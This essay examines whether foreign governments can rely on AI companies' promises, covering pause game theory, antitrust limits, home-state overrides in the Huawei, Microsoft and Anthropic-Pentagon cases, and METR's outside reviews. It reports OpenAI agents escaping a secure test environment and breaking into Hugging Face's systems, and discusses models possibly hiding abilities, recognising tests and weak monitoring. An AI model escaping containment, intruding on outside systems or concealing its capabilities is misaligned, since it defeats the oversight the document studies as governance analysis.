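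Defenders reply that Anthropic changed its rule openly, before the rule required a pause, when it could have kept the rule and quietly broken it. Anthropic says it also rejected the option of defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would be easy. The old policy had already led Anthropic to build better safeguards, and the company credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The defenders also believe that a lone pause could do harm by leaving the frontier to careless developers. A conditional promise avoids that harm, and a company is more likely to keep it because its rivals bear the same burden.

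In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, narrowly concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that Anthropic's new reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

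From a foreign government's standpoint, the critics are right that Anthropic's 2023 promise was not a credible commitment, because the company could end it at will and did so when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. The defenders' claim that a company can keep a conditional promise is more useful for the future, but it is true only in some circumstances.

### When a conditional promise holds

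Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or race. The numbers below are their earnings on an arbitrary scale.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If they play only once, A does better by racing whether or not B races, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

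An unconditional promise does not help. If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B gets 5 by racing and has no reason to stop. A then gets 0, but could get 1 by breaking its promise.

A conditional promise can work if the companies meet again and again, for instance with each generation of models. Suppose that each holds back as long as the other does, and races for ever after a breach. Let w be how much a company values the next round compared with this one. Keeping the promise is worth 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good if

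w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With w at 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9, so the promise holds.

Now suppose each round has a 40% chance of deciding the race, after which neither company gains or loses anything more from its choice. The next round happens only 60% of the time, so it counts for 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just below 0.5. Keeping the promise is now worth about 5.8 and breaking it about 5.9, so the promise fails. It would survive if the chance were 37.5% or less.

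This result depends on strong assumptions. The two companies are identical and know all the numbers, which never change. Each sees any breach before the next round, and the chance that the race ends does not depend on who is racing. The next table compares the two results above with two more cases, one in which a breach goes unnoticed for longer and one in which racing alone earns more.

| Change to the game | Weight on the next round | Weight needed | Does the promise hold? |
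|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 40% chance each round that the race is decided | 0.48 | 0.50 | No |
| The rival notices a breach only after four rounds | 0.80 | 0.84 | No |
| Racing alone earns 12 instead of 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | No |

The third row matters because a company can train a model for months without anyone outside knowing. The second and fourth rows describe what many people in the industry expect. A company that thinks the next model could settle the race has little reason to protect its future dealings with rivals, so conditional promises weaken as the stakes rise. Patell and Guest identified this power shift problem in promises by states.

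The companies may break the promise even when both would do better if both kept it. If each expects the other to race, both will race, because neither can do better by holding back alone. Each needs some way to learn that the other is willing to stop, and the obvious way is to talk.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

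On 12 September Amodei published the first of two essays, partly in response to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

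Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone but made no such promise about the second, which would cost it the most. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. On the same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals.

### The antitrust question

Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money.

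The subscribers object only to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption. If they are right about the law, a company may legally make a promise on its own, which fails in the game above, but not a mutual promise with its rivals, which could hold.

Their case may not succeed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough without some sign of an agreement, and it is debatable whether three executives agreed to anything by publicly endorsing a fourth's essay. But the companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding among themselves was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous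 buildings.

In the September essay, Anthropic's Amodei had already asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether.

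In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test methods or warnings about attacks, which need not slow any company down. It would probably give much less protection to an agreement on how fast to build AI.

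The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September, sets no limit on the pace of development. Basu summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a federal law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. The law would solve both problems because it would bind every American developer, and the companies would not have to agree among themselves. But it would not bind developers abroad. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, so a government he considers authoritarian may doubt that the slowdown is meant to reassure it.

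### What one company has done alone

Anthropic also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). No security incident forced the decision, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

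These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that no company can hold back alone. But they were short, and the companies chose when to start and stop them.

Anthropic's other new measure suggests how much it will promise on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable successors. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, waiting 14 days would use up about 15% of that lead, and waiting 60 to 90 days would use up two-thirds to all of it. Anthropic calls even the 14-day wait an experiment and has not yet written it into the RSP.

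Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

### Where profit supports a promise

Amodei replies to such critics that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic has recruited many people who liked one of its safety practices, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei reports that something similar sometimes happens with customers.

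In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to get hired, which would give its competitors a false impression. A more serious objection is that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, as Amodei admits, so Anthropic pushes its rivals to move faster while showing them how to be careful.

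In the game above, customers could solve the problem on their own. If they paid an extra 2 per round to any company that held back, that company would get 5 when its rival also held back and 2 when its rival raced. Racing would never earn it more, so it would not need a promise from its rival.

Investors may also reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence, because rumours had circulated over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign of a very powerful model. Still, it suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders.

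Altman seems less sure about public markets. According to Basu, he said in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems.

Profit supports some promises much better than others. A bank or hospital will pay for a model that resists hackers and does not leak its data. A company also has its own reasons to guard the weights of a model that was expensive to train. But few customers will pay a company not to build a model, since they would get nothing to use and would share the benefit with everyone else.

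A rival state can therefore put more trust in a company's promise to protect its weights than in a promise to hold back. The rival gains something from protected weights, because thieves and terrorists are less likely to obtain the model. But good security does not stop the company's home state from getting the model, because that state can ask for it, pay for it or order the company to hand it over.

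## Whether the company's own government can override the promise

A company can refuse a request or an offer of money more easily than an order from its own government, and even an honest company may be unable to resist such an order. A foreign state that relies on a company's promise therefore also relies on the company's home state not to order a breach, and the home state has usually not promised this.

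### What a home state can order

Both the United States and China have laws that could force a company to break a promise to foreigners.

| Law | What the government can demand | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | Priority for orders that it considers necessary for national defence | Argue in court that the order exceeds the Act |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | An end to services for people or organisations under sanctions | Apply for a licence, or sue |
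| CLOUD Act (US, 2018) | Customer data that a provider controls, in any country | Ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order |
| National Intelligence Law (China, 2017) | Support, assistance and cooperation with state intelligence work | Very little, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party |

The CLOUD Act exists partly because Microsoft resisted a warrant. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not reach data abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but in March 2018 Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act, with Microsoft's support. The Supreme Court dismissed the case on 17 April 2018, the day that 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Microsoft had resisted in good faith and won in the appeals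 court, but it had to produce the emails once the law changed.

Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators need a warrant or similar legal process to get a foreign customer's files, but a judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer. China's National Intelligence Law requires anyone who helps with intelligence work to keep it secret. A foreign government may therefore never learn that an order has overridden the promise.

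The Defense Production Act bears more directly on AI, because the U.S. government could use it to demand a product. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. The Act protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply with an order. If an order forced an AI company to break a contract with a foreign government, that government would probably recover nothing in an American court.

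### Huawei's no-spy offers

In 2019 European governments were deciding whether Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, could supply equipment for their 5G networks, and the United States was pressing them to exclude it. In April Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche that the company had offered the German interior ministry a "no-spy" agreement, promising to put no backdoors in the networks. In May Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, made the same offer in London to governments generally, including Britain's.

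The offer depended on whether Huawei could refuse an order from Beijing. Ren said it would. Huawei also gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the opinion missed the point, because the written law does little to limit what the Chinese state can demand of a company. Huawei could not point to a court that would protect it if it refused.

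A breach would also have been hard to prove, because a deliberate backdoor can look like an ordinary programming mistake. Even a government that proved a breach would have had a claim against Huawei but not against China.

Germany seems to have understood this. According to German press reports in early 2019, Berlin was also exploring a no-spy agreement with the Chinese government itself. Germany had sought such an agreement with the United States after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, but Washington declined. Germany did not reach an agreement with China either, and no European government appears to have signed Huawei's proposed agreement.

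Germany then wrote part of the idea into law. Since 2021, makers of critical network components have had to guarantee their own trustworthiness before their components can be used. The interior ministry can ban a component despite this guarantee, and may consider whether a foreign government controls its maker. In 2024, German operators agreed to remove Huawei's components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

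British officials had tested Huawei's equipment for years, and in January 2020 Britain allowed the company a limited role in 5G. That May the United States cut off much of Huawei's supply of advanced chips, and British experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for the equipment Huawei would build without them. In July Britain therefore told its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. So a government that relies on a foreign company may have to worry about orders from third countries as well as from the company's home state.

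### Microsoft's promises to Europe

By 2025 some Europeans had similar doubts about American suppliers. Trump had returned to office, threatened Europe with tariffs and refused to rule out taking Greenland by force. European officials began to ask whether Washington could switch off the software their ministries used.

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft president Brad Smith, who had once wanted the industry to become a digital Switzerland, announced five "European digital commitments". Microsoft would expand its European data centres, keep cloud services running during political trouble, protect the privacy of European data, help with cybersecurity, and support Europe's competitiveness. A board of European nationals would oversee the data centres under European law.

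The second commitment addressed the home state. If any government ordered Microsoft to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, Microsoft would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. It offered to write this into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It would also keep copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if the service stopped.

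Microsoft can keep its promise to fight such an order, but it can't guarantee that it would win. The copies of its code in Switzerland are therefore more useful to a government that relies on Microsoft. They wouldn't make an American order less likely, but they would reduce the loss if one succeeded. They might not reduce it much, because the partners would need staff and computers to run the code, and someone other than Microsoft would eventually have to fix its flaws.

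Six weeks later, on 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked him to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent. Carniaux could not give that guarantee, but said that such a transfer had never happened. Microsoft had promised to keep European customers' data in Europe, but this does not prevent such a transfer, because the CLOUD Act applies based on who controls the data, wherever they are stored.

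#### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the Court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies risked heavy penalties if they served him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

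Microsoft disputed the larger claim that it had cut off the Court, and Smith said it had never stopped or suspended services to the Court as an institution. But the company acknowledged that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Who made the final decision remains unclear. When the United States later sanctioned four of the Court's judges, Microsoft left their accounts open and said it had changed its policy.

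For a government deciding whether to rely on Microsoft, it matters little who cut off the service. A European institution lost part of its service because of an American order aimed at one person, with no reported court challenge beforehand. Microsoft's April commitment might not have applied, because it concerned orders to suspend cloud operations and the contracts were for European governments and the Commission. The later decision to keep the judges' accounts open suggests that a company has some room to resist when its customers are watching. Even so, the Court was reported in autumn 2025 to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

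### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with its own government was over how the military could use its Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, the military's version of the usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

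In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration had just renamed the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

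The department answered that a supplier should not constrain the military beyond what the law requires. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In an internal memo, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the military to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

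AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the government's case more generally. It argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to be part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

#### The government's measures

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, his department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage in mind, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

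Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out. He also threatened to use the full power of the presidency, with civil and criminal consequences, if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March the department applied the supply chain label under two laws. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the formal determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

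Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether the Act lets the US government take an AI model without its maker's conditions. For a rival state, this is the most important legal question in the dispute, because the Act might have forced Anthropic to do military work, while the label can only exclude it from that work.

#### Two courts, two answers

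Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington because each law had its own route to court. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the San Francisco court blocked the government's measures on 27 March while the case continued. The Washington appeals court refused to do the same on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

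On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. The government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' AI. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had it. Lin struck down the label under the first law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the wider bans on agencies and contractors.

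On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there was an unresolved dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions, and left the balancing of risks to the president and the secretary.

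Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Lin and the appeals court disagreed about both the law and how Anthropic's limits worked. Lin described the two prohibitions as purely contractual, so Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had used the ordinary commercial Claude. The appeals court majority was more concerned with restrictions inside the model. It wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of such models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

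A limit built into a model is more reassuring to a foreign state than a limit in a contract, because the home state cannot remove a built-in limit by renegotiating. But the majority treated built-in limits as a reason to exclude the supplier. If that reasoning stands, the more firmly an American company commits to limits its own government cannot remove, the more easily that government can label it a risk.

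#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to accept it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

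Anthropic therefore entered December with one label struck down and the other in force. The remaining label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems, but it may have wider effects. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

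Still, the government has kept working with the company. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and four days after the September ruling Anthropic signed the Joint Commitment at the White House alongside Trump. Michael, who called the company hostile in March, is now building the system for AI developers to warn the government about security flaws.

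### When foreign states see no difference

The dispute might at least show rival governments that American AI companies are separate from the American state, which those governments have not always believed. For example, Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power, according to the 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite.

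DeepMind was an unlikely arm of the American state, since it was based in London and its founders had publicly described their condition against military use. Either the Chinese researchers did not know about the condition or it did not reassure them. Google's removal of its own weapons pledge in 2025 can only have strengthened their reading. However, this evidence covers only military researchers, whose job is to look for threats, and the Chinese leadership may see things differently.

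Patell and Guest give two further reasons why the distinction between company and government may not reassure anyone. The government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, and the two may become more closely connected as AI grows more powerful. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and its competitors are already an example of the first. A rival's belief that a company serves its government can also be dangerous even if it is mistaken, because the rival will act on it.

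A company's own government can require changes to its products that undermine its security promises to other states. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the US chipmaker Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. But members of the US Congress had proposed a law that would require advanced chips to reveal their location. Even if Nvidia was telling the truth about its existing chips, it could not guarantee what Congress would require in future ones.

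American officials make the same assumption about Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging service, to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent called this a mistake. Each government is probably more suspicious of the other's companies because it knows what it can demand of its own.

### What a public refusal proves

Anthropic's supporters could reply that the best test of a company's sincerity is whether it publicly refuses its own government and accepts the consequences. A company that secretly served the Pentagon would probably not have spent months in court against it, or risked billions of dollars in business just before going public. Huawei could only say that it would refuse its government, whereas Anthropic did refuse, and its emails and contract terms are now in court records that a foreign government can read.

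The refusal could also benefit Anthropic, because a company known for its principles can attract staff and customers. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. But it would take a great deal of goodwill to make up for being shut out of military work, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two limits.

The limits offered less to foreigners than to Americans. The limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, which a rival government would fear at least as much as mass surveillance. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have helped foreign soldiers and civilians, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

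A rival also learns something about the home state from such a dispute. Let h be the chance that the home state will demand a breach during the period that matters, s the chance that the company will refuse, and g the chance that the government will get what it wants despite the refusal. The chance that the promise holds is then

p = 1 − h + h × s × (1 − g).

The table supposes that the rival begins with h and s both at 50%, and that the refusal raises s to 90%.

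| What the rival believes | p if the government seldom prevails (g = 20%) | p if it usually prevails (g = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dispute | 70% | 55% |
| After it, trusting the company more | 86% | 59% |
| After it, also expecting a demand (h = 90%) | 75% | 26% |

If the government usually prevails, the company's resistance makes the promise only four percentage points more likely to hold. If the dispute also persuades the rival that such demands are likely, the rival's estimate that the promise will hold falls to less than half its earlier level, even though the company has behaved as well as anyone could ask. None of these figures reaches the 90% a rival needs before relying on the promise when a broken promise would harm it nine times as much as a kept one would help it.

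Whether the government has prevailed depends on what was promised. It won the right in the appeals court to exclude Anthropic, but Anthropic never had to drop its two limits, so the company's promise about its own conduct has survived. If a rival state wanted to keep AI out of American autonomous weapons, however, the government can turn to other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei dismissed the safeguards in it as "safety theater".

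After a government victory, directors of companies that were not in court also know that refusing may cost billions of dollars and that a court may uphold the penalty. A rival should therefore lower s for every other American developer while raising s for Anthropic.

If the full court rules for Anthropic, the rival could lower g, at least for penalties of this kind, and give more weight to any American company's refusal. But even the most favourable ruling would protect only Anthropic's freedom to refuse. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

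## Whether outsiders can check a company and punish a breach

Anthropic's refusal became public because both sides argued about it openly and then went to court. A company that quietly broke a promise would leave no such record, so a foreign government that wants to rely on a promise needs a way to check what the company does and a way to punish a breach. It needs both because an auditor may see everything but have no power to punish anyone, and a regulator that can impose large fines may never hear of the breach.

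The table shows who can do what to American AI companies in December 2026.

| | Home state | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Reports that California requires, and auditors that the companies have agreed to hire | Tests that a company agrees to, and information that the EU can demand about models sold there |
| Punishing | Fines under California law, and loss of government contracts | Fines or exclusion, if the company does business there |

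### What METR could see at Anthropic

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also listed weak points in this argument, including that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed.

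METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version, and the reviewers judged the company's evidence without gathering any of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

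The reason for the low risk matters to a government that plans to rely on Anthropic for several years, because good safeguards might keep the risk low, but any protection that comes from the models' limited capability will disappear as they improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. It has also responded to criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

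METR saw much more in its next study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, but could decline any request. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive them. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

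A doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of one test for whether Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign government could not settle the matter because Anthropic took the measurements and held the data.

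METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on that evidence, but not always what the evidence was.

Anthropic had announced better terms on 15 October, while that study was still under way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that a METR team would get access like an employee's and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can still demand redactions of some sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it cannot veto METR's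 conclusions.

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. The new terms address neither objection, although METR's willingness to publish criticism is some evidence of its independence.

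Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, raises a different objection. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from those friendly to the companies.

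Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has broken its promise. If a reviewer with full access would catch 80% of breaches, a clean review should lower the estimate to about 2%. If the reviewer reads only the company's own account and would catch 40% of breaches, a clean review should lower it only to about 6%. The estimate would also fall only to about 6% if the reviewer had full access but the rival thought there was a 50% chance that the reviewer would keep quiet about a breach they found.

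### Why more openness can be dangerous

Anthropic's redactions are an example of the trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control, where the openness that reassures one side may expose the other. If one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

Some weapons leave plenty of room between these limits. For example, a satellite can count missile silos without revealing how to build a missile. AI leaves less room, because much of the evidence of what a company is doing would also help others do the same.

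An inspector with a copy of a model's weights could test the model thoroughly, but would then possess it. If the inspector worked for a rival state, the inspection would give that state the capability it feared. The company could instead let the inspector question the model through a controlled connection. This would reveal much of what the model can do, but not whether the company has a second, more dangerous model elsewhere.

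A promise to slow down is mostly a promise about how much computing power a company uses and what it does with it, so training data and records of computing power are the natural evidence of a breach. But they also show competitors which methods work. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it cannot publish, and told METR that it made the redactions because the information risked speeding up other developers. That reason may be sincere, but it also lets the company withhold the evidence that outsiders most need.

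A go-between can ease the problem by seeing everything and publishing only its conclusion, which is roughly METR's role. This works only if both sides trust it. A Chinese ministry has little reason to trust an American non-profit working in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic would not give a Chinese inspector the same access.

### When the inspector is a foreign government

Britain inspected Huawei's products for about a decade under an unusual compromise in which the Chinese company owned the laboratory and employed the inspectors. Fortune (2019) reports that Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre to ease British fears about its telecommunications equipment. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to Huawei's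 British subsidiary. Huawei employees with British security clearance studied the company's source code there. A board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw them and reported to the government every year.

The compromise let Britain learn what was in the equipment without Huawei having to hand its code to a competitor. Its weakness was that the inspectors worked for Huawei. The accountants Ernst & Young therefore audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

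The centre's findings were critical of Huawei, its owner. In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, which it did not believe were the result of Chinese state interference (Skadden, 2019). One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library. The board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks (South China Morning Post). In 2020 it disclosed a flaw of "national significance" and had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's repair plan (Converge Digest). In 2021 it found "no overall improvement" in software quality over three years (Total Telecom).

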